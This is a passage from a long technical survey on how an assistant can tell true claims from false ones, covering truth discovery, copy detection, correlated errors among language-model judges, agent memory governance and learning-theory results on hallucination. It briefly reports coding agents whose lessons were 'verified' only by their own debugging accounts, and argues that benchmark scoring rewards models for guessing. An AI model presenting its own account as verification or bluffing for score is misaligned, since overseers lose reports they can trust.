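The same holds for the other two pairs. Suppose that verifiers 1 and 2 agree on 74 percent of claims, 1 and 3 on 66 percent, and 2 and 3 on 62 percent. With *x* defined as 2*p* − 1, these rates give *x*₁*x*₂ = 0.48, *x*₁*x*₃ = 0.32 and *x*₂*x*₃ = 0.24. Multiplying the first two products and dividing by the third gives *x*₁² = 0.64. If *x*₁ is 0.8, then *x*₂ is 0.6 and *x*₃ is 0.4, so a developer can recover the three accuracies, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, without checking any claims.

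But *x*₁ could also be −0.8. The accuracies are then 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, which produce exactly the same rates of agreement even though all three verifiers are usually wrong. More data of the same kind would measure the agreement more precisely but would not show which solution is correct. Excluding the second solution requires an assumption, such as that at least one of the verifiers is right more often than not.

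Ground-truth labels are expensive, but a few could replace that assumption. If verifier 1 is right on four of five claims that the developer has checked independently, the odds that its accuracy is 0.9 rather than 0.1 rise by a factor of 729.

Labels can't fix the method if the verifiers share errors. Suppose that all three are 70 percent accurate, but verifiers 1 and 2 read the same directory and so agree on 90 percent of claims. Verifier 3 works independently and agrees with each of them on 58 percent. The equations then estimate accuracies of 95 percent for verifiers 1 and 2 and 59 percent for verifier 3. The method overestimates the two verifiers that share a source and underestimates the independent one. The data don't reveal this mistake, because the equations have a solution for almost any three agreement rates, whatever produced them.

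The assumption about errors on true and false claims matters too. Three verifiers that accept everything agree on every claim, so the equations give them perfect accuracy. A fourth verifier would give six rates of agreement for four unknowns. A poor fit could then reveal a pair with unusually similar errors, but it would not reveal an error that all four share to the same degree.

### Truth discovery, and how copying misleads it

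Truth-discovery methods apply the same idea to many sources at once and estimate the truth of the claims along with the reliability of the sources. Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published the classic version in 1979. They had in mind clinicians who record different answers about the same patient when nobody knows the right one. In outline, the method works as follows:

1. Take the majority's answer to each question as a first guess.
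2. Estimate each source's error rates by comparing its answers with the current guesses.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer, giving more weight to the sources that now look accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the figures settle.

If a question has two possible answers and a source of accuracy *p* is equally likely to err whichever one is true, the source gets the weight ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). A source that is right 90 percent of the time has a weight of 2.2, which is more than the combined weight of five sources that are right 60 percent of the time. Dawid and Skene also allowed a source to make some kinds of mistake more often than others. The mirror solution remains, but starting from the majority's answers usually leads to the solution in which most sources are better than chance.

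Google researchers led by Xin Luna Dong applied this approach to the web in *Knowledge-Based Trust* (2015). They rated websites by the accuracy of their facts, whereas search engines had relied heavily on links from other sites. The program that extracted the facts also made mistakes, so they estimated its errors separately from the websites'. Otherwise an accurate website could have received a poor rating because the program misread it.

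A rating also needs enough claims from each source. In *Grading the Narrators*, Raja (2026) tried to use audit results to grade four transmitters of claims taken from physics textbooks. The process recovered three of the four grades, but the transmitter with the highest fault rate appeared too rarely in the audited sample to be graded. Having too few claims to grade a source is probably the usual situation on the open web, where an assistant may meet most websites only once or twice.

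Sources that share errors cause a deeper problem. Suppose each claim has two possible answers and every website independently repeats the popular one 90 percent of the time, but the popular answer is true for only 70 percent of claims. Any two sites then agree on 82 percent of claims, exactly as they would if each were 90 percent accurate, though each is only 66 percent accurate. The method therefore estimates how closely each site follows popular opinion. With more websites, it could identify the popular answer with near certainty, but that answer would still be false for 30 percent of claims.

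Copying is easier to detect than a shared belief because copied mistakes are distinctive. Dong and colleagues (2009) reasoned that a question usually has one right answer and many wrong ones, so independent sources should often share the right answer but rarely the same wrong one. If two independent sites are each right 80 percent of the time and choose among ten equally likely wrong answers when they err, they give the same wrong answer to 0.4 percent of questions. If one site instead copies 80 percent of its answers from the other, that figure rises to 16 percent. One shared mistake therefore multiplies the odds of copying by 40, while one shared right answer multiplies them by only 1.2. This evidence of copying still doesn't show which site copied the other.

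To use this test, a program must identify which answers are wrong, which it does with the truth-discovery method. The two methods can correct each other as long as most of the answers are sound. Suppose that seven of ten directories copied the wrong Sunday hours for a business and three checked the hours by phone. The wrong hours win the first vote, so the seven gain weight, the three lose it, and the wrong hours win by more in the next round. The copy detector then treats the seven as sharing a correct answer, which is weak evidence of copying. It could still identify the copying if the seven also shared mistakes on other questions where better sources outvoted them. If shared errors win the vote on those questions too, neither method can correct them.

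Kohli tested the Dawid-Skene method on nine language models that judged how pairs of sentences relate. On the main dataset, the method was right on 70.7 percent of items, compared with 72.0 percent for a simple majority vote. On three other datasets, it scored 0.8 points higher than majority vote, 0.1 points lower, and the same.

### How often do language models make the same mistake?

If models made unrelated mistakes, a developer could ask several of them the same question and trust the majority answer. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' mistakes are unrelated, using the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions from one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions from another. Two good models agree on most questions simply because both are right, so for each pair the researchers took only the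 questions both got wrong and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42 percent of the time on the first leaderboard, against 12.7 percent for random choice, and 60 percent of the time on the second, against 33 percent. Models from the same company or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues controlled for company and architecture. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 gave the same answer to 99.87 percent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

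On some questions, nearly every model chooses the same wrong answer. In *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), all 37 models tested failed the same 160 of about 12,000 problems, and on one problem all 37 chose the same wrong answer out of nine. Shared errors can also make a majority vote less accurate than the best single model. In the benchmark *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. For 98.4 percent of the questions, at least one model had the right answer, but the vote could not show which one.

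When verifiers can only accept or reject a claim, any two that are wrong about it agree. The value of their agreement as evidence therefore depends on whether they err on the same claims, which the error correlation measures. Kohli tested nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 1,000 items that 100 people had already labelled. The models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Their error correlation was 0.39, which made the nine equivalent to 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas Kohli's model of independent voting predicted fewer than one. Their unanimous verdicts were wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with a predicted 0.02 percent.

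Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the answer scored as correct was the one most of the 100 people chose. But ambiguity can't be the main explanation, because the nine models were still worth only 2.7 independent judges on items where at least 80 percent of the people agreed. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

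Newer models are more accurate, but their remaining errors are not more independent. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 which of two responses was better, on 400 pairs with known preferred answers. Each model was right 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their error correlation was 0.56, and all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Ten judges built from five smaller open-weight models, each with two kinds of prompt, had an error correlation of 0.21 on a larger set of pairs. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports a correlation between these two values for 21 judge configurations that checked product descriptions for online shops.

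| Source | Judges | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues, open-weight models | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Hossain and colleagues, frontier models | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

Choosing models from different companies helped in the SynthAVE panel, where correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families. It made almost no difference among the frontier models that Hossain and colleagues tested. Combining frontier with open-weight models helped more. A panel of eleven models, six of them frontier, was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, while the six alone were equivalent to 1.9.

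But a panel with a higher effective number can still be less accurate. The mixed panel's majority was right on 91.5 percent of pairs, while the majority of GPT, Claude and Grok was right on 93.3 percent with an effective number of only 1.4. Hossain and colleagues also reversed up to a fifth of the reference answers, in chosen places, to simulate a group of judges being misled together. The apparent effective number rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the majority's verdicts became less reliable, so a developer who monitored only that number would have thought the panel was improving.

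All these experiments used questions with reference answers, and several concerned preferences or the relation between sentences. The correlation could be higher or lower on claims from the open web, so an assistant's developer would have to measure it on a labelled sample of the claims the assistant encounters.

### Counting origins instead of copies

If copies add no evidence, a verifier should group reports by common origin and count the groups. This idea is old, and Raja's method borrows from the Islamic scholars who judged sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. They recorded the chain of people who passed on each saying, graded every person in it, and gave the chain the grade of its lowest-graded member. Several independent chains could raise a saying's grade. Raja applies the same rules to the websites, programs and models that pass a claim along, but the method does not cover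 collusion between sources.

The web seldom supplies such a chain, so a program has to infer it. *Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) compared the wording of 200,000 English news articles from 2017 to 2019 and linked 18.9 percent of them to a near-copy from another outlet. This probably underestimates copying, because the sample held only about 28 percent of the collection, so many matching articles were missing. Of the 150 linked pairs it classified, most were news-agency stories (52), articles shared between outlets with the same owner (40) or other syndicated material (22), while 27 were false matches caused by shared text such as login pages.

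Copies of a report can make a model more likely to accept a false claim when it has no other information. Metales and colleagues gave four models false claims about invented people, supported by either one news report or three identical reprints from different outlets. Llama 3.2 accepted 6 percent of the claims after one report and 71 percent after three reprints, and phi4 went from 21 to 90 percent. Both are small models and not typical of the current frontier. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is larger, accepted 93 percent after one report, so reprints could raise its rate only slightly.

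Telling a model that reports are copies does not reliably make it count them as one. When a note explained that the three reports were reprints of one story, Llama 3.2 and phi4 accepted about as many false claims as before. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted no claims, true or false. It had accepted 64 percent of the false claims after a single report without a note, and would have stayed near that figure if it had counted the three reprints as one report.

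A model can even recognise that two papers come from the same study and still count them as independent evidence. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (Krishna, Harit and colleagues, 2026) tested this with medical trials, which often produce several papers each. GPT-5.5 read the main report of a trial of the migraine drug erenumab. Asked which of two further papers came from a separate trial, it chose correctly in all ten attempts. But when asked to weigh the later paper from the same trial as evidence, it counted that paper as independent confirmation in all five attempts. It made the same error with trials of an asthma drug and a kidney treatment. In each of two further cases, an explicit instruction to group papers by trial reduced the error from four of five attempts to none, though the instruction had mixed effects on other models. Five cases are few, and repeating a question tests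 only how stable the answer is.

Removing the copies before they reach the model may be safer. Metales and colleagues simulated a month of news in which each lie had one origin and ten copies. A text-matching program grouped the copies, and the judging model received only the earliest report from each group. The share of lies that phi4 accepted fell from 57 to 33 percent, and the shares for the other three models fell by between 10 and 22 percentage points. The share of truths accepted fell by at most 4.2 points on average.

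Counting the groups without a judging model worked badly. A rule that accepted any claim with two apparent origins let in 57 percent of the copied lies. The program recognised each copy with probability 0.92, so it missed at least one of ten copies with probability 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or 0.57. A single missed copy looks like a second origin, so someone spreading a lie can get it accepted by making more copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because they had only one source.

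Rewording defeats text matching much more easily. When a language model paraphrased 200 articles, the program linked none of them to the originals. In *Epistemic Guard*, Maxwell (2026) reports a similar limit for his software, which merges near-identical web pages before counting them. It grouped every set of copies when about 15 percent of the wording was changed, 40 percent of the sets when about 30 percent was changed, and none when about 45 percent was changed.

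Metales and colleagues had more success by comparing names, numbers and quotations, which a rewrite usually keeps. Their test treats a later report as a copy if fewer than 40 percent of these items are new. It caught 91 percent of phi4's rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs of independent reports. When phi4 also added invented details, the test caught 74 percent. It caught only 17 percent of the real articles that journalists had based on a shared source, presumably because journalists tend to add new facts. The test also can't detect when two sources agree on a lie in advance and write separate reports, because neither report is a copy.

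Agreement among an assistant's own records also needs to be checked for a shared origin. In *When Not to Write Memory*, Qi, Xu and Li (2026) studied agents that save lessons from earlier work. Five agents may report the same lesson because each discovered it independently, or because all five read the same outdated note. The proposed system, GovMem, groups reports that share a prompt, a tool or an earlier event, looks for counterevidence, and works out where the lesson applies. It then saves the lesson, rejects it or sends it to a person. The main measure is false promotion, the share of saved lessons that should not have been saved.

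In a synthetic test, saving whatever agents repeated often enough gave a false promotion rate of 59.7 percent. GovMem reduced this to 4.0 percent and still saved 96 percent of the good lessons. Qi and colleagues had built the test around the signals GovMem uses, so a good result was likely. They then tested GovMem on 120 human-labelled candidate lessons from their own projects. Its false promotion rate was 3.2 percent, or one bad lesson among 31 saved, compared with 37.1 percent for a simpler rule that checked sources and scope. On the held-out lessons, GovMem's rate was 11.1 percent, with an uncertainty range from 0 to 37.5 percent.

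GovMem achieved this largely by sending 69 percent of the 120 candidates to a person, and it saved only 45 percent of the good lessons by itself. A much simpler rule, which sent every candidate with non-independent support to a person, had almost the same false promotion rate (3.3 percent), saved 88 percent of the good lessons and needed a person for 49 percent of the candidates. Most of the benefit seems to come from not counting linked reports as independent support, and the more elaborate system added little.

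The result was worse on work by outside coding agents. Two reviewers examined 133 candidate lessons that Qi and colleagues had flagged as especially important to check. After settling their disagreements, the reviewers rejected 114, left 19 for further review and found none safe to save automatically. Eleven of the rejected lessons had passed an automatic verification check, but the apparent verification was usually routine output from testing software, a list of files or the agent's own account of its debugging. Grouping these reports by origin could not have made them evidence, because none of them showed that the lesson was true.

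## What does learning theory prove about telling true from false by examples alone?

Mistaken and copied sources cause much of an assistant's difficulty in telling true claims from false ones, but learning theorists have shown that some difficulty can remain even if every source is truthful. In their basic models, a learner reads only true claims and eventually reads all of them. For many collections of possible truths, it still can't determine whether another system ever produces a false claim.

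### Settling on the truth in the limit

In 1967 E. Mark Gold described learning as a game between a learner and an adversary, an imaginary opponent who makes the task as hard as the rules allow. Gold was interested in how anyone could learn a language from examples of its sentences, but the game works the same way with true claims:

1. The learner has a list of candidates. Each candidate is a complete set of claims that might be exactly the true ones.
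2. The adversary secretly picks one candidate as the truth.
3. The adversary shows the learner true claims one at a time, in any order and with any repetitions, but must show every true claim sooner or later.
4. After each claim the learner names a candidate, and nobody tells it whether the guess is right.

The learner identifies the truth in the limit if, from some point on, its guess is right and never changes. A collection of candidates is identifiable if a single learner can do this whichever candidate is true and for every permitted order of the examples. The collection may be infinite as long as it is countable, meaning its members can be numbered first, second, third and so on.

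Suppose the possible claims are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the true ones are {1, …, *n*} for some unknown *n*. The learner can guess that *n* is the largest number it has seen. If *n* is 40, the guess is right from the moment claim 40 appears. But the learner never finds out that it has succeeded, because claim 41 might come next.

If we add one more candidate, under which all the numbered claims are true, no learner can identify the larger collection. Dana Angluin proved in 1980 that a collection can be identified exactly when every candidate has a tell-tale, a finite set of its own claims that no strictly smaller candidate contains. For {1, …, 40}, claim 40 is a tell-tale, because every smaller candidate lacks it. The added candidate, the set of all natural numbers, has no tell-tale, because any finite set of numbers has a largest member *m* and so fits inside the smaller candidate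 {1, …, *m*}.

Tell-tales matter because true examples can't refute a guess that is too large. If a learner guesses {1, …, 30} when the truth is {1, …, 40}, claim 31 will eventually prove it wrong. If it guesses that every claim is true, no example will contradict it. Labeling each claim true or false removes this problem. Gold proved that a learner can identify any countable collection if the stream contains every claim with its label, as *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) recounts.

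### Deciding whether a generator ever errs

A generator is a system that outputs claims, such as a language model, and developers call its false output hallucination. In *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) adapted Gold's game to study whether a program could detect hallucination. Their detector reads true claims as before, but it can also check whether a candidate contains a given claim and whether the generator can output that claim. After each example, it judges whether the generator can output anything false. It succeeds if all its judgments are correct from some point on.

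A detector that works for every generator exists if and only if the collection of candidates is identifiable. The proof that identifiability is sufficient is simple. A learner that has identified the truth can go through all possible claims in order and look for one that the generator can output but the truth does not contain.

The other direction turns a detector into a learner. The learner drops any candidate that is missing an example seen so far, which eventually removes every candidate that lacks some truth. It also runs the detector on each remaining candidate, as if that candidate were a generator's output, and the detector eventually reports an error in every candidate that contains a falsehood. The learner names the first candidate on the list that passes both tests, and eventually that candidate contains exactly the truths.

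The numbered claims show why a detector can fail. The truth is either {1, …, *n*} for some *n* or all natural numbers, and the generator can output every number. It therefore never errs if all the claims are true, and otherwise it errs. The adversary proceeds as follows:

1. Show 1, 2, 3 and so on until the detector's verdict is "never errs". This must happen, because if the numbers went on rising for ever, all the claims would be true.
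2. Suppose the last number shown was 40. Show 40 again and again until the verdict is "errs". This must happen too, because if nothing new ever came, the truth would be {1, …, 40} and the generator's claim 41 would be false.
3. Show 41, 42 and so on until the verdict is "never errs" again, then repeat the last number as in step 2, and continue in this way for ever.

If the detector ever stopped changing its verdict, it would be wrong about one of the possible truths. If it keeps changing, every number eventually appears, so all the claims are true and the detector has failed to settle on "never errs". More computing power wouldn't help, because the proof places no limit on how the detector reaches its verdicts. (Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with a different collection, the multiples of an unknown whole number. That example doesn't work, since a learner can identify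 the number as the greatest common divisor of the examples.)

Letting the learner name several candidates wouldn't help here either. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (2025) studies learners that may do this as long as one candidate is right. For the numbered claims, two candidates are enough: {1, …, *m*}, where *m* is the largest number seen, and the set of all numbers. But these two candidates lead to opposite verdicts on the generator.

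Karbasi and colleagues also proved that labelled falsehoods make detection possible for every countable collection. Here the adversary must show every possible claim, true or false, with a correct label. The detector answers "never errs" until it sees a claim labelled false that the generator can output, and then it answers "errs". If the truth is {1, …, 40} and the generator can output 41, the detector will have changed its answer by the time it sees the label on claim 41. An answer of "errs" is final, but "never errs" is provisional because the next label might reveal a mistake.

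The method relies only on the labels, because it doesn't use the list of candidates. The theorem guarantees success only if the labels eventually cover every false claim, but a developer has to obtain them independently of the sources and can get only a sample. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled falsehoods a detector needs and whether it could cope with wrong labels.

### Why it is easier to generate truths

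Producing new true claims is much easier. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's game but asked the learner to output a true claim it hasn't yet seen. They proved that one algorithm can do this for every countable collection of candidates. After some finite time, all its outputs are true and new. Every candidate must be infinite, since the algorithm would otherwise run out of new claims.

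The numbered claims meet this condition if we add claims 0, −1, −2 and so on, which are true under every candidate. The detector still fails, because the adversary can show the next negatively numbered claim instead of repeating claim 40. But a generator can succeed at once, without determining whether claim 41 is true, by outputting only negatively numbered claims that it hasn't seen.

Generating is easier than detecting mainly because a generator can choose claims that are true under every candidate not yet ruled out, while a detector must judge claims that someone else chose. An assistant is in the generator's position when it decides what to volunteer, and closer to the detector's when it reads a claim about Sunday hours in a directory.

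Not every collection has such obviously safe claims, so Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general algorithm looks for critical candidates. A candidate is critical if it fits the examples and lies inside every earlier candidate on the list that also fits them. At step *t* the algorithm examines the first *t* candidates and outputs a new claim from the last critical one. Simply using the first candidate that fits could fail. If that candidate were the set of all integers, the algorithm would never abandon it and might output claim 41 for ever when the true claims stop at 40.

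This works because if a candidate listed before the truth lacks some true claim, it is ruled out when that claim appears. Once these are gone, the earlier candidates that remain all contain the truth, so the truth is critical from then on. Any critical candidate further down the list must be contained in the truth, so its claims are true. Kleinberg and Mullainathan stress that the algorithm cannot learn which candidate is the truth.

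However, the algorithm may sacrifice breadth by restricting its outputs to an ever narrower part of the truth. They compare this to mode collapse, in which a generative model produces only a small part of what it should. According to Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, Kleinberg and Wei later limited this loss with an algorithm whose outputs make up at least half of the truth for every countable collection. No algorithm can guarantee more, because the adversary may show the other half first.

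### Why calibrated models produce falsehoods

Other work uses probabilities instead of an adversary. In *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2024), Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala considered arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which nobody can infer from other facts. Suppose a model trains on 1,000 documents that each give one person's birthday, and 200 of these birthdays appear in only one document. A standard statistical estimate, due to I. J. Good and Alan Turing, is that about 20 percent of further documents would give a birthday the model has never seen.

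If the model writes each kind of text as often as it occurs in the world, it must also produce unseen birthdays about 20 percent of the time. Nothing in the training data shows which of these are right, so nearly all are false. Kalai and Vempala proved that the rate of false output is at least about the share of facts that appear once, minus an allowance for miscalibration and sampling error. They assumed that the training documents are true and drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and that plausible falsehoods far outnumber unseen truths. The result does not cover facts that follow a rule, such as products of numbers.

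Calibration here is about how often a model writes something, not how confident it claims to be. A model that answered "I don't know" about every unseen birthday would avoid the errors, but its output would no longer match the training text.

Kalai, Nachum, Vempala and Zhang generalised the argument in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). They imagined a test in which half the items are truths drawn from the training distribution and half are falsehoods drawn evenly from *E* plausible ones. Any model can serve as a classifier for this test by accepting a claim when its probability of writing it exceeds 1/*E*. If the classifier is wrong on a share *m* of the items, the model's rate of false output is at least

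2*m* − *V*/*E* − δ,

where *V* is the number of plausible truths and δ measures miscalibration, as the gap between the total probability that the model gives to the accepted claims and their total frequency in training.

The bound adds up the classifier's two kinds of mistake, accepting falsehoods and rejecting truths. Each falsehood that the classifier accepts has a probability above 1/*E* under the model, so the share of falsehoods accepted is at most the model's chance of writing one of them. The claims that the classifier rejects must have the same total probability under the model as in training, to within δ. The truths among them can make up at most *V*/*E* of that total, so the rest falls on falsehoods. If the classifier is wrong on 10 percent of the items, and *V*/*E* and δ are each 1 percent, at least 18 percent of the model's output is false.

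Generating is harder than judging here, the reverse of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's result, because a calibrated model has to reproduce the full range of its training text. Their generator can keep to a narrow range of safe claims.

Developers also train models further after this first stage, which could remove many of the errors. Kalai and co-authors argue that common tests discourage this. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. With *t* at 0.9 the deduction is nine points, so guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90 percent. The arithmetic is correct, but the explanation also assumes that developers choose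 and train models to do well on the common tests. It doesn't show that false output is unavoidable, and a developer who scored answers differently could expect less of it.

### When the learner reads its own output

An assistant's stream of examples may include its own earlier claims. Researchers have observed models deteriorate after training on generated text. In *Language Generation with Replay*, Racca, Valko and Sanyal (2026) studied the problem theoretically by letting the adversary mix the generator's earlier outputs, including false ones, into the stream. Whether these replayed outputs do harm depends on how soon the generator must become reliable.

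| The generator must be reliable after | Finite collections | Countable collections | Uncountable collections |
|---|---|---|---|
| A number of distinct examples fixed in advance | Unaffected | Unaffected | Unaffected |
| A number that may depend on the truth | Unaffected | Some fail | Some fail |
| A time that may also depend on the order of examples | Unaffected | Unaffected | Some fail |

If the number is fixed in advance, the generator can repeat the first example, which is certainly true, until it has seen enough different ones. It makes no mistakes during this time, so none can come back.

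The failure in the middle row occurs because the generator's own outputs can raise the count of examples without adding information. Suppose the truth is either all the positive numbers or, for some *n*, the numbers up to *n* including zero and the negatives. The adversary shows 1 to *d*, where *d* is large enough for the generator to be reliable if all positive numbers are true. It then returns each output as the next example. The generator must output new positive numbers, and each one raises the count of distinct examples. But the same stream could occur if the truth were the numbers up to *d*. Once the count is high enough for the generator to be reliable in that case too, every output must be new and true under both candidates. This is impossible, because only 1 to *d* are true under both and the generator has already seen them all.

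Racca and colleagues found an algorithm that achieves generation in the limit for countable collections even when its own output can appear among its examples. It uses an example as evidence only if it hasn't previously output that claim. It also avoids outputting certain claims that would distinguish one remaining candidate from another. If one of those claims appears, it must have come from outside, so the algorithm can use it to rule out a candidate.

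The algorithm relies on a perfect record of what it has produced. An assistant could record its every output word for word, but it would often fail to recognise a paraphrase of one on a web page. For some uncountable collections, even one returned output makes generation impossible. If the generator must name a whole candidate that contains no falsehoods, rather than produce one claim at a time, replay can make it fail even with a finite collection.

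### When some of the examples are false

The theorems on detection assume that every unlabelled example is true. Karbasi and colleagues made this assumption so that bad data couldn't explain their impossibility result. The assumption is unrealistic for the web, and a single false example can prevent identification. Li and colleagues consider a collection in which each candidate makes every claim true except one. With clean examples, a learner can keep guessing that the false claim is the first one on a fixed list that it hasn't yet seen. If one example may be false, an adversary can show every claim, and the examples then fit all the candidates equally well.

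Generation is possible with more false examples. *Language Generation with Infinite Contamination* (Mehrotra, Velegkas and colleagues, 2025) proves that it remains possible for every countable collection if the share of false examples shrinks towards zero, even if infinitely many are false and the adversary leaves out many truths. Breadth is harder to guarantee. If infinitely many examples are false, however rare they are, no algorithm can guarantee to cover a fixed positive share of the truth for every countable collection.

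If the share of false examples doesn't shrink, generation itself can fail. In the assistant's stream, one claim in five is false. Suppose there are six endless groups of claims and six candidates for the truth, and each candidate makes a different group false and the other five true. The adversary takes a claim from each group in turn, so under every candidate one example in six is false, which is within the limit of one in five. The stream is the same whichever candidate is true, so the generator can't learn from it which group to avoid, and any claim it outputs is false under one of the candidates. Mehrotra and colleagues showed that a share *c* of false examples is harmless for collections of up to 1/*c* candidates, so this couldn't happen with five or fewer.

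### How far the theorems reach

Johnson (2004) describes how people have used Gold's theorem to argue that children must be born with some knowledge of language, although scholars disagree about what the theorem shows. The results on detection also need careful reading.

These results concern a detector that must work for every generator, including those with infinitely many possible outputs. If a generator has only finitely many, a detector will eventually be right if it outputs "errs" until all of them have appeared among the true examples. The same method works for a single claim, such as the pharmacy's Sunday hours. A real model that writes answers of limited length has finitely many possible outputs, so strictly speaking the impossibility theorem doesn't apply to it. But this detector only applies the closed-world rule, so it could be wrong for years about a truth that few sources state.

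In practice, then, the lack of a time limit matters more than the impossibility. Kleinberg and Mullainathan give an example with just two candidates, the set of all strings of letters and the set of those with even length. A learner can identify the truth in the limit by guessing the even-length set until an odd-length string appears, but no number of even-length strings proves that an odd-length one won't come next. A generator doesn't have this problem, and for any finite collection of candidates there is a number of examples after which it can be reliable. A user who needs a correct answer today needs something like the stricter forms of success that Gold also defined, according to Wikipedia's *Language identification in the limit*. In these, the learner must announce that it is right or must be right by a set time.

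The adversary's freedom to choose the order of the examples matters less than one might expect. Karbasi and colleagues say their results also hold for examples drawn at random. Mehrotra and colleagues studied an adversary who can't show hard examples much too early, and found that identification was still mostly impossible. In the numbered-claims case, the adversary already shows the claims in the most natural order, with pauses.

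Restricting the subject matter can help a great deal. Suppose the only claims are about the opening hours of known shops, and each shop has only one set of hours. A true example then refutes every other claim about that shop, so it also provides labelled falsehoods. If truthful sources eventually gave every shop's hours, a detector could succeed. Many subjects lack this structure. For example, biographies of a composer rarely list the cities he never visited. The models also assume that the truth never changes, but opening hours do change.

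Karbasi and colleagues leave open whether a detector could tell if a generator's share of false claims exceeds some threshold. For some collections, even this easier task is impossible. Suppose the generator can output every number. If the truth is {1, …, 40}, nearly all its possible outputs are false, but if all numbers are true, none are. The adversary's strategy therefore also defeats a detector that only has to distinguish no errors from almost all errors. The easier task is trivial for other collections, such as one where either every claim is true or exactly one is false. No detector can determine whether a generator that outputs everything ever errs, but the false share of its possible outputs is zero either way. Nobody has yet worked out in general which collections make the task impossible and which make it trivial.

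Panigrahi and colleagues allow a generator to keep making mistakes forever, as long as its long-run error rate stays below a limit. They proved that for every rate above zero, some collection permits generation at that rate but no lower. These collections are all uncountable, because a generator given true examples can handle every countable collection with finitely many mistakes. If repeated claims are counted each time, a generator that repeats its true claims often and its false ones rarely can have a low error rate even if most of its distinct claims are false.

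The generator with six candidates can also meet a guarantee that allows some errors. If it outputs a claim from each group in turn, one output in six is false whichever candidate is the truth. It can't guarantee a lower rate, because every output is false under at least one candidate, so its error rates under the six candidates add up to at least 100 percent. In this worst case, 16.7 percent of its output is false, the same share as in its examples and far above the 2 percent that the assistant's developer promised.

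## How well do present systems screen and keep what they learn?

Worst-case theorems give little indication of how often a working program goes wrong. The longest record of such a program comes from NELL, the Never-Ending Language Learner, which a group at Carnegie Mellon University started in January 2010 and which was still reading the web in 2017. NELL is much older than today's chatbots, but like the assistant, it accepted some of the claims it found on web pages and used them to judge later ones.

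### Seven years of reading the web

*Toward an Architecture for Never-Ending Language Learning* (Carlson, Betteridge and colleagues, 2010) reports that after 67 days NELL held over 242,000 beliefs, about 74 percent of them correct. NELL started with 123 categories, such as cities and birds, and 55 relations, such as which sport an athlete plays, with 10 to 15 examples of each. Four components then proposed new claims. A phrase component learned wordings that tend to appear around known examples. A list component found lists and tables on the web that contained known examples and took their other entries as candidates. A spelling component judged names by their form. For example, a name ending in "college" probably belonged to a university. A rule component looked for patterns among NELL's existing beliefs, for example that athletes in the NBA play basketball.

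NELL accepted a claim as a belief if one component gave it a confidence above 90 percent, or if several proposed it with lower confidence. It also applied constraints, such as that nothing can be both a city and a drink. These rejected some bad claims and supplied negative examples to learn from, since every known city was an example of something that isn't a drink. In a talk, Mitchell (2010), who led the project, reported that the phrase and list components had a precision (the share of accepted claims that are correct) of 41 and 59 percent for categories when they learned separately, and 90 percent when they learned together under the constraints.

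NELL's accuracy fell over its 67-day run. Several people judged a random sample of 100 beliefs that NELL had accepted in each third of the run. They rated 90 percent correct in the first third, 71 percent in the second and 57 percent in the last. Sampling error could move each figure by up to ten points, which is too little to explain the fall. The judges also counted a claim as correct if it had once been true, such as the name of a team's former coach, so the share that was still true may have been lower.

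Carlson and colleagues give two reasons for the decline. The easy claims ran out, and NELL's mistakes led to more mistakes. For example, NELL had correctly classified cookies as baked goods. It then learned the phrase "are enabled in" as a sign of baked goods, because web pages about browsers often say that cookies are enabled. From that phrase, it proposed that "persistent cookies", files that websites leave on a computer, were baked goods. The spelling component also supported this claim because the name ended in "cookies", and NELL accepted it, although the phrase and spelling components had both relied on the same earlier belief.

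The confidence scores had a similar weakness. The phrase component gave a claim supported by *c* learned phrases a confidence of 1 − 0.5ᶜ. Four phrases therefore produced 94 percent, enough for acceptance without any other component, even if all four tended to fail on the same pages. The damage varied widely by subject. In samples of 25, claims about scientists and record labels stayed almost entirely correct, but precision for card games, a subject that attracts casino spam, fell from 40 percent to 20 and then to zero. NELL accepted 2,472 new entries in that category in the last third alone.

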